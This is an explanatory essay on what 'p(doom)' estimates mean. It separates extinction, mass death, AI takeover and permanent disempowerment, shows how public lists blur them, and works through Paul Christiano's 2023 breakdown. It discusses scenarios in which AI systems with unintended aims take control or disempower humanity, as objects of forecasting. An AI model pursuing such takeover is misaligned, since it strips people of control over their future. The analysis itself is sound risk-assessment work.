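# Splitting the probability of AI doom by outcome, time horizon and severity

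## What a probability of doom has to specify

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is an informal name for a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence leads to a disaster for humanity. AI researchers, heads of AI companies, forecasters and journalists quote such estimates, usually as a single percentage. Most have in mind AI systems that surpass people at nearly every task and pursue aims nobody intended, though some also include disasters caused by people who use AI to build weapons or seize power. People who use the term have not agreed on what counts as doom or on a deadline for it.

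Suppose Anna and Ben both put the probability of AI doom at 10%. Anna means a 10% chance that AI will have killed every human by 2050. Ben means a 10% chance that humans will survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their own future because of AI, with no limit on when this happens. They may still disagree sharply about the risks from AI. Ben could put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 60% and still give the same answer.

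Tim Tyler, a programmer sceptical of doomsday warnings, used the term "p(doom)" in comments on the web forum LessWrong in 2009 and 2010. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in November 2021 in a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The conversation appeared in 2022 as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. It is unclear whether Shah's use of the term derives from Tyler's. The term became widely known only in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

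### Five outcomes

Extinction means that no humans remain alive, though some forecasting questions also count outcomes with a small number of survivors. Mass death means that a stated large share of humanity dies, such as 10% or more than half, whether or not the species survives. An AI takeover means that AI systems that do not share human values come to govern the world, even if nobody dies. Permanent disempowerment, which is what Ben had in mind, means that humans survive but lose for good the ability to decide humanity's future.

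Extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development, alongside its premature extinction. Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives examples other than extinction: a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, a totalitarian regime that technology makes permanent, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can never again support nearly as many people.

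Greaves also argues that the end of the human species need not be an existential catastrophe. Humans might evolve into another species, or successors with comparable intelligence and sentience, including artificial ones, might replace them. From an impartial point of view, she argues, neither would have to be a disaster. In her view, the best definition of existential catastrophe based only on extinction would be the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

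Whether humans go extinct and whether the future keeps its value are separate questions. A reader of Nathan Barnard's post *Taboo P(doom)* proposed sorting outcomes into four boxes by their answers to these two questions. Barnard objects that a single number mixes the death of literally everyone with a future in which people live very good lives but humanity misses 99.99% of the value open to it. He means value on a total utilitarian view, which ranks futures by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. How much such a loss should count is disputed.

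The two meanings were conflated early. In the 2021 exchange, Shah's summary of Yudkowsky's argument mentions goals that would lead to extinction and, within two sentences, the expectation of an existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe is also the outcome under discussion when he writes "p(doom)" later that day. Conflating the two is fairly harmless for anyone convinced that AI systems in control would kill everybody, because existential catastrophes short of extinction would then hardly ever occur. Another reader of Barnard's post thinks that arguments of this type entrenched the habit, but now finds it plausible that AI systems could take control of the future and spare humanity. In that case, the habit hides an important difference between outcomes.

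The table shows how the outcomes relate. One outcome lies inside another if it cannot happen without the other happening too.

| Pair of outcomes | Relation | Cases to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction and existential catastrophe | Extinction lies inside | Exception: successors of equal worth replace humans |
| Extinction and mass death | Extinction lies inside | Exception: births dwindle over generations, with no wave of deaths |
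| Extinction and permanent disempowerment | Exclude each other as final outcomes | Disempowerment requires survivors |
| AI takeover and mass death | Overlap | A takeover may kill nobody; people may kill billions with an AI-designed pathogen and remain in charge |
| AI takeover and extinction | Overlap | A takeover may leave survivors; a pathogen may leave none, with no AI system in charge |
| AI takeover and permanent disempowerment | Overlap | People may win control back; they may also hand it over for good to systems that do share their values |
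| Mass death and existential catastrophe | Overlap | Survivors may rebuild; a permanent dictatorship may kill few |
| Permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe | Overlap | The systems in charge may preserve most of the future's value; humans may also ruin it while still in control |

Apart from the two exceptions, a person's probabilities of mass death and of existential catastrophe must each be at least as high as their probability of extinction. For the overlapping pairs, one probability doesn't set a minimum for the other. For example, someone who puts AI takeover at 30% could consistently put mass death at 2% or at 50%.

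### Two rules of probability

The floor follows from the rule that a broader event is at least as probable as any narrower event inside it. Every future in which humanity goes extinct also has an existential catastrophe, and futures with an existential catastrophe but no extinction can only add to the probability of existential catastrophe. If A cannot happen without B, then P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A), so P(B) is at least as large as P(A).

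Deadlines work the same way, since extinction by 2050 also counts as extinction by 2100. Because Anna gives extinction by 2050 a 10% probability, she must give at least 10% to both extinction by 2100 and existential catastrophe by 2050. If she gives 7% to either, she contradicts herself.

This rule holds for cumulative risk, the probability that the event happens at least once by the end of a period. The risk within a single decade may well fall over time, and converting between the two figures takes care. The rule also doesn't cover the probability of a state of affairs on a particular date. "Humans are alive but powerless" can be more probable for 2100 than for 2200, because they may have died out in between.

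The other rule is that the probability of at least one of two events is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). The last term is subtracted because adding P(A) and P(B) counts the futures with both events twice. If two outcomes exclude each other, as extinction and permanent disempowerment do when both are final outcomes, P(A and B) is zero and the probability of either one is P(A) + P(B).

The figures for a third forecaster, Clara, are invented and cover the period to 2100. Mass death here means that AI causes the death of more than half of humanity.

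| | Mass death | No mass death |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 9% | 11% |
| No AI takeover | 6% | 74% |

Clara's probability of a takeover is 9% + 11%, or 20%, and her probability of mass death is 9% + 6%, or 15%. Her probability of at least one of them is 26%. Adding the 20% and the 15% gives 35%, which is too high because it counts the 9% chance of both twice. Suppose she also gives extinction a probability of 5%, all of it included in the 15% for mass death. She could then truthfully give her p(doom) as 5%, 15%, 20% or 26%, depending on which outcomes she counts as doom. If she published only the 20% and the 15%, readers could work out only that her probability of at least one of the two is between 20% and 35%.

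Surveys often report a group's median forecast, which is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size. If the same people answer two questions and each person follows the ordering rule, the medians follow it too. However, adding the medians for two separate outcomes may not give the median of their total. Suppose three people put extinction at 1%, 1% and 10%, and permanent disempowerment at 1%, 10% and 1%. The median for each outcome is 1%, and these add up to 2%. But the three people's own totals are 2%, 11% and 11%, so the median total is 11%.

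### What fixes a forecast

A probability of doom is a forecast that someone could in principle check once it specifies an event, a threshold, a deadline, a cause and any condition it assumes. The choice of event also matters in practice. Barnard imagines two people with the same p(doom), one worried about AI that kills humans to use their atoms and the other about a slow loss of control in which nobody dies, and suggests that preventing these outcomes would probably require different interventions.

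For deaths, the threshold is a matter of counting. Existential catastrophe needs a threshold as well, and Greaves offers a way to set one. She compares the loss from an event with the loss from immediate, painless extinction, measuring both in expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Write V for the expected value of the future as things stand, V(C) for its expected value if event C happens, and V(X) for its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

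V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X)),

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests that α might be 90%, and adds that 50% would also be reasonable.

The choice of α can determine whether an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose V is 100, V(X) is 0, and a takeover leaves the future with an expected value of 30. The takeover destroys 70% of that value, so it is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the chance of every event and on how bad each would be, but report different probabilities of existential catastrophe because they chose different values of α.

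Deadlines vary at least as much. King's (2024) post *Stop talking about p(doom)*, which urges people who work to reduce AI risk to abandon the term, lists among its possible meanings that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years and that it does so within 80 to 200 years. As Greaves points out, humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe. A forecast of extinction with no deadline is therefore nearly certain to come true unless it specifies that the extinction is premature or that AI causes it.

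Another problem with outcomes that must be permanent is that a judge in 2100 may be unable to tell whether one has happened. Greaves describes a dictatorship that takes over the world and uses AI to make its rule unbreakable. Only its inner circle knows that the rule is unbreakable, and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. Her intuition is that the catastrophe occurs when the dictatorship takes power, and that a later discovery of the truth would only be evidence of it. On that reading, a forecast of permanent disempowerment by 2100 can come true in 2060 without most of humanity knowing. The forecast is still meaningful, but nobody can score it the way they would score a forecast about deaths.

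The cause matters because AI could contribute to a disaster that no AI system sought. A terrorist group might release a virus that an AI system helped to design, or a faulty AI warning system might set off a nuclear war. Some forecasters would count both as AI disasters, while others would count only deaths that AI systems cause in pursuing their own aims. By the ordering rule, the broader definition gives a probability at least as high as the narrower one, and it could give a much higher one for someone who worries mainly about misuse.

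The last thing to specify is the condition. King's list also includes the probability that, if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work people can do) arrives, we die shortly afterwards. It includes the same probability for superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability. Clara's 5% for extinction is not conditional on either system arriving. Suppose she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and thinks AI cannot cause extinction without it. Her probability of extinction by 2100, given AGI by then, is 5% divided by 50%, or 10%. If she instead thinks only superintelligence could cause extinction, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by then, her probability given superintelligence is 20%. King's "shortly afterwards" also counts from the system's arrival, so if AGI came in 2095, the period would run past Clara's deadline.

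People leave some conditions unstated. One person may quote the risk if companies and governments carry on as they are, while another may already have allowed for the chance that they change course. A commenter on Barnard's post noted that "the probability that we're doomed" can also mean the probability that disaster is already inevitable. Somebody could consistently give disaster a 30% chance of happening but only a 5% chance of being already inevitable, because the ordering rule requires only that the second figure be no larger than the first.

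## Public lists of p(doom) figures and what the speakers said

Most readers encounter p(doom) in lists of percentages beside well-known names. Wikipedia keeps a list of about 40 people, and PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, keeps another. In late 2026 the figures on Wikipedia's list ran from 0% for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to 99.999999% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of that spread comes from real disagreement about AI, and the rest arises because the people on the list gave probabilities for different events.

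PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* uses "doom" for any very bad outcome. This usually means an AI takeover, but it can also mean a biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, social collapse after a cyberattack, or a nuclear war that AI sets off. PauseAI warns that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon. For scale, it has listed familiar dangers alongside people's estimates, including one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a year of weekly BASE jumping and the yearly risk of a shark attack. The list gives a period or a number of attempts for these dangers, which many of the entries for people lack.

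### What six of them said

Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer and 2024 Nobel laureate in physics, has given similar figures for several different events. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. The next day the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton whether he believed there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), he answered that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, but that 10% did not seem unreasonable. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he also called it "very foolish" to assume a figure as low as 1%. The outcome and the deadline both came from Derbyshire's question.

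Coxon had mentioned two deadlines. *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that his figure of more than 10% was for the next ten years. He also warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability for that. Combining the two statements produces a more than 10% chance of extinction by about 2030, which is a stronger claim than either.

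A month later, Hinton gave the Guardian an estimate with a longer deadline. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) paraphrases him as putting the chance that AI causes human extinction in the coming decades at 10–20%. This is compatible with his September figure, which had an earlier deadline. But he had also said in September that he thought the window for such a catastrophe had shrunk from 30–50 years to 10–20 and then to ten or less. If he thinks most of the danger lies in the next ten years, the longer deadline should add little to the probability.

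Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's number had no basis in science or research. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could happen. He said people would not get into a car if they heard it had a 10% chance of overturning. If we take him at his word, he is giving a warning, and the difference between 10% and 20% carries little information.

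His older figures referred to different things. In 2023 he gave a roughly 10% chance of catastrophic consequences for humanity. At an event in June 2024 he said his own impression was more than 50%, but 10–20% after accounting for what other people think. An earlier version of PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* described his entry as the chance of extinction in the next 30 years if AI is unregulated. The later version instead notes that he recently said "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity. The other 50% includes many futures in which people survive but the outcome isn't good.

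The table compares Hinton's two latest statements with those of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who with Hinton are often called the godfathers of AI; Elon Musk; and Yampolskiy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2023 statements by Amodei and Bengio. "Unstated" means that the item is missing from the quote in circulation, though the speaker may have said more at the time.

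| Speaker and date | Words used or reported | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans (from the question) | Within a decade (from the question) | Unstated |
| Hinton, October 2026 | 10–20%, in a Chinese paraphrase | AI causes human extinction | The coming decades | Unstated |
| Amodei, October 2023 | 10–25% that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong" | A disaster on the scale of civilisation; number of deaths unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
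| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% that "things go really, really badly" | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Bengio, July 2023 | 20% "that it turns out catastrophic" | A catastrophe of unstated size | Unstated, though one input looks ten years ahead | None; the figure allows for AI falling short of human level |
| Musk, March 2024 | 20% that AI destroys humanity, in a headline's paraphrase | Destruction of humanity | Unstated | Unstated |
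| Yampolskiy, March 2024 | "I am at 99.999999%" | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Yampolskiy, June 2024 | 99.9% that AI wipes us out, in a headline's paraphrase | Extinction | 100 years, according to Wikipedia's note | Unstated |
| LeCun, 2024 | Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out | Extinction, by implication | Unstated | Unstated |

Amodei's wording could include disasters that most people survive, and it sets no deadline. Hinton's figure is for the death of everyone within ten years. Even if the two agreed on how likely every possible future is, Amodei's figure would have to be at least as high as Hinton's because it covers a broader class of outcomes. Their order on a ranked list is therefore weak evidence of which of them is more worried.

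Bengio's 20% is the only one of these figures that comes with part of the calculation behind it. ABC News reported that his inputs included a 50% probability of AI reaching human-level capabilities within a decade, and a more than 50% probability that AI systems or people would turn the technology against humanity at scale. If the second figure assumes the first, multiplying them gives more than 25%. His 20% must then allow for something else, perhaps attacks that fail. If the catastrophe he has in mind requires human-level AI within the decade, his probability given such AI is 20% divided by 50%, or 40%. The 40% is the figure to compare with an estimate that takes human-level AI for granted.

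Yampolskiy has given two figures for the chance of doom, 99.9% and 99.999999%. The first leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping doom, and the second leaves 1 in 100 million. If both refer to the same event, they differ by a factor of 100,000 on the chance that things go well, although they look almost the same on a list. He gave the higher figure in a post on X, where a link to PauseAI's list was the only hint of what he meant.

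Wikipedia lists LeCun's p(doom) as below 0.01%, with a note comparing the risk to that of an asteroid strike. The chance of a strike depends on the time period, so the comparison implies a number only if that period is specified.

### How definitions get lost

Some entries on the lists are based on statements that gave no number. Wikipedia lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at "more than 0%", but its notes record only that Altman considers the risk big enough to take seriously and that Hassabis thinks it is worth researching very carefully. Nearly everyone else on the list could truthfully give the same answer.

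Listed dates can also mislead. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is listed at roughly 5–50% with a date in May 2025. The source is a question-and-answer session from May 2011, and the listed date is the day an editor looked it up. A reader who takes the date at face value would think Legg had considered ChatGPT and later developments before giving his answer.

Wikipedia's notes include some definitions. Geoffrey Irving's 50%, from October 2026, assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives 5–50%, depending on the definition of doom, and counts scenarios in which humans doom themselves with AI as one of the causes. Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, gives 40%. According to PauseAI, most of the remaining 60% comes from the possibility that people pause AI development, so his figure already accounts for the chance that his campaign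 succeeds.

Notes that qualify a p(doom) figure are easily dropped from a list. PauseAI once specified that its figure for Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was for AI takeover, but later removed the note. It also removed the 30-year deadline and the "if unregulated" condition from Hinton's entry.

Details also get lost when researchers cite the lists. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a review of dangers from AI, Grey and Segerie (2025) write that researchers in a 2023 survey estimated "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". The survey question, however, covered extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Elsewhere in the review, Grey and Segerie list permanent disempowerment and direct human extinction as separate forms of existential risk. After the survey figure, they also warn that definitions of doom vary and that many experts give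 no timeframe, but anyone who copies only the sentence with the number will miss that warning. The mean is also a poor guide to a typical answer, since the median was 5%.

A list of twelve names and percentages appears between the survey figure and the warning, and Grey and Segerie cite Wikipedia and PauseAI among others as its sources. It gives 46% for Paul Christiano without specifying the outcome, although he had published several probabilities for different outcomes. The list also includes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 2022, Karnofsky discussed a scenario in which AI transforms the world very soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%. Wikipedia turned this into a p(doom) of 10–90%, and Grey and Segerie list him at 50%, the midpoint of that range. If their figure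 comes from that range, it presents his criticism of overconfidence as a forecast and omits the scenario he assumed.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write that many experts see around a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction, and cite a survey, Wikipedia's list and a page of quotations. Much of that material concerns broader outcomes, as they show when they later quote Bengio and Amodei word for word. This difference affects their argument because they contrast a 10% chance of extinction with the much smaller risks that the nuclear industry and others already guard against strictly. They could reply that, in their view, AI systems capable of permanently disempowering humanity would plausibly drive it extinct as well. But part of the 10% would then rest on their own view of what follows a takeover, and readers who doubt that view could not take the figure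 from the experts alone.

The research group AI Impacts keeps a more careful list, which gives the outcome beside each figure and often the deadline. It lists Joseph Carlsmith at more than 10% and Nate Soares at 77% for an existential catastrophe by 2070 from advanced AI that plans and acts strategically. Because the event and the date are the same, the gap between them is real disagreement. Toby Ord has two entries: a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and a 20% chance that humanity does not survive in charge of its future if something more intelligent than people appears this century. Wikipedia has room for only one figure and uses the 10%. Some entries on the AI Impacts list still have no deadline, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's near-certainty that AGI will kill "literally everyone".

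### Ambiguity that nobody notices

The meanings of p(doom) that Isaac King lists in *Stop talking about p(doom)* raise different questions, such as whether language models can become AGI, whether AGI would quickly turn into superintelligence, and whether superintelligence is hard to align. If two people haven't said which probability they are discussing, one may argue about the first question while the other argues about the last. King writes that the podcaster Lex Fridman, whom Wikipedia lists at 10%, apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any point in the indefinite future. He also notes that many people use the term for nuclear war and climate change.

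A reader of King's post imagined a conversation between two people who define doom differently. Alice and Bob both think it very likely that AI will disempower humanity, and neither is much concerned that it will kill everyone. Alice counts disempowerment as doom and gives her p(doom) as 90%. Bob counts only extinction, so he asks why AI would kill everybody. When Alice asks for his figure, he says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that he puts disempowerment at 5%, when he puts it at 95%.

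They agree almost completely about what will happen, but they seem to disagree. Neither finds out that their actual disagreement is about values, because Bob thinks AI is worth having even if it leads to disempowerment. The replies to the comment then ran into the same problem with the term "existential risk", which the commenter had used for both extinction and disempowerment. Someone objected that the term doesn't cover disempowerment. Others answered with Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, and one of them thought it better to ask directly about extinction or AI takeover.

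In 2026, the AI safety researcher Max Harms said that one of his main complaints about p(doom) was its ambiguity. He describes people who give their p(doom) as about 0% even though they think AI may well kill 99.999% of humanity, because they think it would keep a few thousand people alive for science or for trade with aliens. Others leave out a gradual loss of control because they are thinking of the next five or ten years. Still others mean "this century", which could be the 74 years to 2100 or the next 100 years.

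Harms doesn't object to vague statements such as "I'm worried about AI risk", because listeners know that they have learned little about the speaker's view and can ask for more. But "P(doom) = 40%" looks like a complete answer, so listeners fill in their own definition without noticing. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion pointed out that two people who exchange the same number may also conclude that they agree, even though their numbers describe different things. The exchange then leaves them less aware that they don't know each other's views.

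Another of his complaints concerns the difference between a person's own impression and their view after taking other people's into account. If one person guesses that a jar holds 1,000 beans, a second who would have guessed 5,000 might see that guess and write down 3,000. Their independent guesses average 3,000, but the written ones average 2,000 because they count the first guess twice. Averaging a p(doom) list has the same flaw if people on it have moved towards one another's figures. The move can be large. In 2024, Hinton's own impression was above 50%, but deferring to others brought his figure down to 10–20%.

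Harms also worries about p(doom) figures stated without conditions. He has met people who give a low p(doom) because they think racing ahead would be extremely dangerous and therefore expect humanity to slow down. Their number alone makes them sound as though they see no need for caution.

Liron Shapira, who asks every guest on his show *Doom Debates* for their p(doom), writes that if everybody's answer lay between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of a debate. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. Some dispute the idea of giving a probability at all, and others answer with something like 0.1%. He thinks a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball became much clearer once Tegmark had said above 90% and Ball below 0.1%, because those answers explained most of their differences over policy. He would ask for p(doom) first,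 even though the question may yield only about one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

A rough answer works when both people mean roughly the same outcome. It can still work despite some disagreement over deadlines and wording, but it fails when someone gives very different probabilities to extinction and disempowerment. Bob's 5% would put him below Shapira's range, alongside people who think AI is nearly harmless, although he considers the loss of human control almost certain. The people who expect a few thousand survivors would also fall below the range.

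Other commenters saw no real problem, since anyone can define the term when they ask or answer. One gives his figure as the chance that everyone dies within a generation of superintelligence, and adds that more complicated bad outcomes are also likely. Another remarked that most people won't answer without first stating a timeline and a couple of conditions. Defining the term this way is good practice in conversation and takes only a sentence. It helps less in public, because anyone who compiles or cites a list can keep the number and leave out the definition. Harms's complaint therefore applies most to published figures, because readers can't ask what the speaker meant.

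In a small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, 21 people marked the mildest of eleven scenarios that they would still call doom. The scenarios ranged from a catastrophe of suffering to a future in which everyone is much better off but inequality grows. In between were futures in which AI keeps about a thousand people on a space station, kills perhaps 10% of humanity, or takes control without bloodshed while human welfare rises quickly. About 80% of respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. One who did argued that even a light-touch AI government that barred humans from settling space would greatly reduce the expected value of the future. Another reader rejected several of the middle scenarios as unstable because he thought that people who are powerless and in the way soon end up dead.

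The poll is very weak evidence of how common each definition is. Even in a random sample of 21, a result of 80% would be compatible with a true share of about 60% to 90%. This sample wasn't random, because forum users chose whether to answer and some may have come from LessWrong, where the organiser had posted a link. People who answer a poll about definitions of doom may also have thought about the term more than most people who quote a figure.

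Even fewer people answered the follow-up questions. Twelve gave a probability for a catastrophe with mass loss of life if AGI arrives, and their median answer was 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass loss of life was also 15%. These outcomes can't both happen, so someone who gave 15% to each would have a p(doom) of 15% if only mass death counts and 30% if disempowerment counts too.

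## Paul Christiano's 2023 breakdown into takeover, mass death and a ruined future

The 46% that some lists give for Paul Christiano comes from a short LessWrong post about his views on "doom". Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique that made ChatGPT possible, and once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models with human intentions. In late April 2023, by then at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, he discussed the dangers of AI on the podcast *Bankless*. He published the post within days, explaining in the comments that he wrote it because some people had misinterpreted a few numbers he quoted on a podcast, presumably this one.

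Press coverage of the interview shows how easily that could happen. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* quotes him as seeing "a 10-20 percent chance of AI takeover, [with] many [or] most humans dead". The headline gives only the top of the range and replaces "AI takeover" with the vaguer "AI Apocalypse". The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’* reported that he saw a significant chance of AI leading to the destruction of humanity. Anyone who saw both headlines could wonder whether he meant 20% or 50%. His post gives a figure close to each, but for different events.

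### Three totals that overlap

Christiano separates extinction from other bad futures. He also distinguishes deaths caused by AI from deaths with other causes that follow soon after it. AI could speed up technological change so much that people die from something else, such as a war with new weapons. He wouldn't call those deaths "from AI", but he doubts that the distinction would comfort most people.

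Christiano defines a takeover as rule by AI systems that don't share human values or care a lot about helping people. He says such a future may not be terrible, though he expects it to be pretty bad on average. His ten-year periods begin when people build powerful AI, meaning AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Total | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15%: AI systems that humans build take over; 7%: those systems don't, but they build smarter AI and a takeover follows some day |
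| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11%: because of a takeover; 9%: for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22%: takeover; 9%: extinction without a takeover; 15%: other failures, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people driving themselves crazy |

The three totals overlap because the 46% includes both the 22% for takeover and the 9% for deaths without a takeover. Rearranging the parts gives five kinds of future that don't overlap.

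| Kind of future | Probability |
|---|---|
| Takeover, and most humans die within ten years | 11% |
| Takeover, and most humans survive the ten years | 22% − 11% = 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die within ten years | 9% |
| Neither, but humanity ruins its future in another way | 15% |
| No irreversible ruin within ten years | 100% − 46% = 54% |

The second and fourth rows add up to 26%, the probability that humanity ruins its future but most people survive the ten years. Christiano doesn't state this figure, but it makes up more than half of his 46% for a ruined future. The probability of a takeover, mass death or both is 31%. He could have truthfully given his p(doom) as 20%, 22%, 31% or 46%.

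The 26% is correct only if the 15% for other failures includes no futures in which most people die within the ten years, and if every takeover happens within that period. The 7%, however, is for a takeover "some day further down the line". When a reader asked about this, Christiano replied that almost all his probability of takeover fell within the ten years and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the rest. If 2 percentage points belonged to later takeovers, the 46% would drop to 44% and the 26% to 24%.

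He also counts every future in the 9% as ruined, even though survivors might recover from a war that kills most people. This assumption affects the 46% total for ruin but not the 26% for ruin without mass death. If humanity recovered in two-thirds of those futures, or 6 percentage points, the total would fall to 40% and the part involving mass death would fall from 20% to 14%, which still leaves 26%.

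Several readers drew diagrams to see how the numbers fit together. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces one that shows how futures flow from one outcome to the next, and warns that the specific flows are guesses. Christiano's numbers don't determine all of them. For example, he doesn't divide his 11% probability of deaths in a takeover between the AI that humans build and the smarter AI that comes later.

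### What readers still found unclear

One reader asked whether "dying" meant everyone, and whether it would count if AI left too few survivors for humanity to continue. Christiano replied that by "most" he meant more than half of humans, and that his probability of this was fairly close to the fraction of humanity he expected AI to kill on average. The two would be equal if AI killed either everyone or nobody, but they can also be close in less extreme cases. For example, if an average of 75% of people died in the 20% of futures with mass death, and an average of about 6% died in the other futures, the expected fraction would be 15 points plus about 5, or about 20%.

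Christiano labels the 9% as the probability that most humans die without a takeover in his total for mass death, but as "additional extinction probability" in his total for a ruined future. He admitted that he had been imprecise. He had assumed that the probabilities of mass death and extinction were very similar, and thought this was roughly true, but wasn't sure exactly what his view was. The two outcomes could be very different, since a war that killed 60% of humanity would leave more than three billion people alive. He never gives a separate probability of extinction, and the 20% total for mass death can't be used as one.

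Dividing 11% by 22% gives 50%, which looks like the chance that most humans die if AI takes over. As another reader noticed, however, the 11% is part of a total that covers only the ten years after powerful AI, while the 22% has no deadline. Write d for the probability of a takeover that kills most humans after those ten years. Then

P(most humans die because of a takeover, given a takeover) = (11% + d) / 22%.

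If d is 3%, as in the reader's example, the answer is 64%. The 50% is therefore a minimum for deaths at any time, though it is correct for deaths within the ten years. We can't work out d from Christiano's reply that nearly all takeovers would come early, because AI systems that took over in year five might not kill most people until year fifteen.

Another reader used the post to question Vitalik Buterin's views. Buterin had put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, which implied that at least three-quarters of doom would involve extinction by that date. The reader divided Christiano's 20% by his 46% to get 43%, and guessed that Christiano's equivalent figure was below 30%, because mass death may leave survivors and powerful AI may not arrive until the 2040s. The 43% isn't a strict upper limit, because if powerful AI came in 2030, an extinction in 2045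 would fall outside Christiano's ten years but still come before 2050. Even so, the comparison shows that early extinction makes up a larger share of Buterin's p(doom) than of Christiano's, although Buterin's total is much lower.

Christiano told readers that his figures assumed some effort to prevent a disaster. With no effort to avoid a takeover, he would raise his 15% estimate for human-built systems to about 50%. If nobody ever made an effort, he thought an eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first. He doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent scenario, since it is hard to separate government policy from the voluntary measures companies would take anyway.

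The commenter he was answering had given more than 95%, but on the condition that whatever measures people tried proved insufficient. Unlike the condition that nobody tries, this excludes futures in which the problem is easy enough for modest measures to work, which raises the probability. Christiano still thought the gap between 50% and 95% reflected a real disagreement, because he wasn't persuaded that takeover was a strong default.

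A commenter who put the chance of an irreversibly ruined future at 80–90% provides the clearest evidence that the breakdown corrected a misunderstanding. They had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%, and concluded that the two of them disagreed less than it had seemed. The commenter doesn't explain the earlier impression, but 20% is close to Christiano's figures for takeover and for mass death. Anyone who mistook either figure for his estimate of all irreversible ruin would have underestimated it by about half. The commenter also asked what to call the broader outcome, because "AI risk" seemed wrong when 24 of the 46 percentage points in Christiano's estimate involved no takeover.

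### Half a significant figure

Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without any new evidence. If his 46% for a ruined future moved between 33% and 66% while his 20% for mass death stayed the same, the probability of ruin without mass death would range from 13% to 46%. The 26% for that outcome is therefore even less certain than the two figures it is calculated from. The gap between 20% for mass death and 22% for takeover is also too small to mean anything.

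Christiano considered some of his figures better founded than others. Only the 15% for a takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. He had thought about the other questions, which account for 31 of the 46 percentage points, only "a bit in passing". He thought the percentages added little to his summary in words: AI takeover is a real possibility, a great deal will happen in the ten years after powerful AI is built, and the world is reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover or other failures.

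A commenter who offered a rival breakdown included this kind of doubt in his numbers by setting aside 33% for outcomes that fit none of his categories. He gave 24% to takeover, about 7% to disasters caused by misuse and 36% to things going fine. In about half of the takeovers he imagined, many people went on to live reasonable lives, so he put the chance of everyone dying at 15–20%. His takeover figure was close to Christiano's 22%, but he thought this mostly showed how little can be learned from explicit probabilities in this field.

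### A breakdown by cause

In 2025, a blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, divided the risk differently. He gave a 2.6% probability to misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers didn't intend, killing or disempowering everyone. He gave about 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in the near future. If these don't overlap, they add up to about 10.6%.

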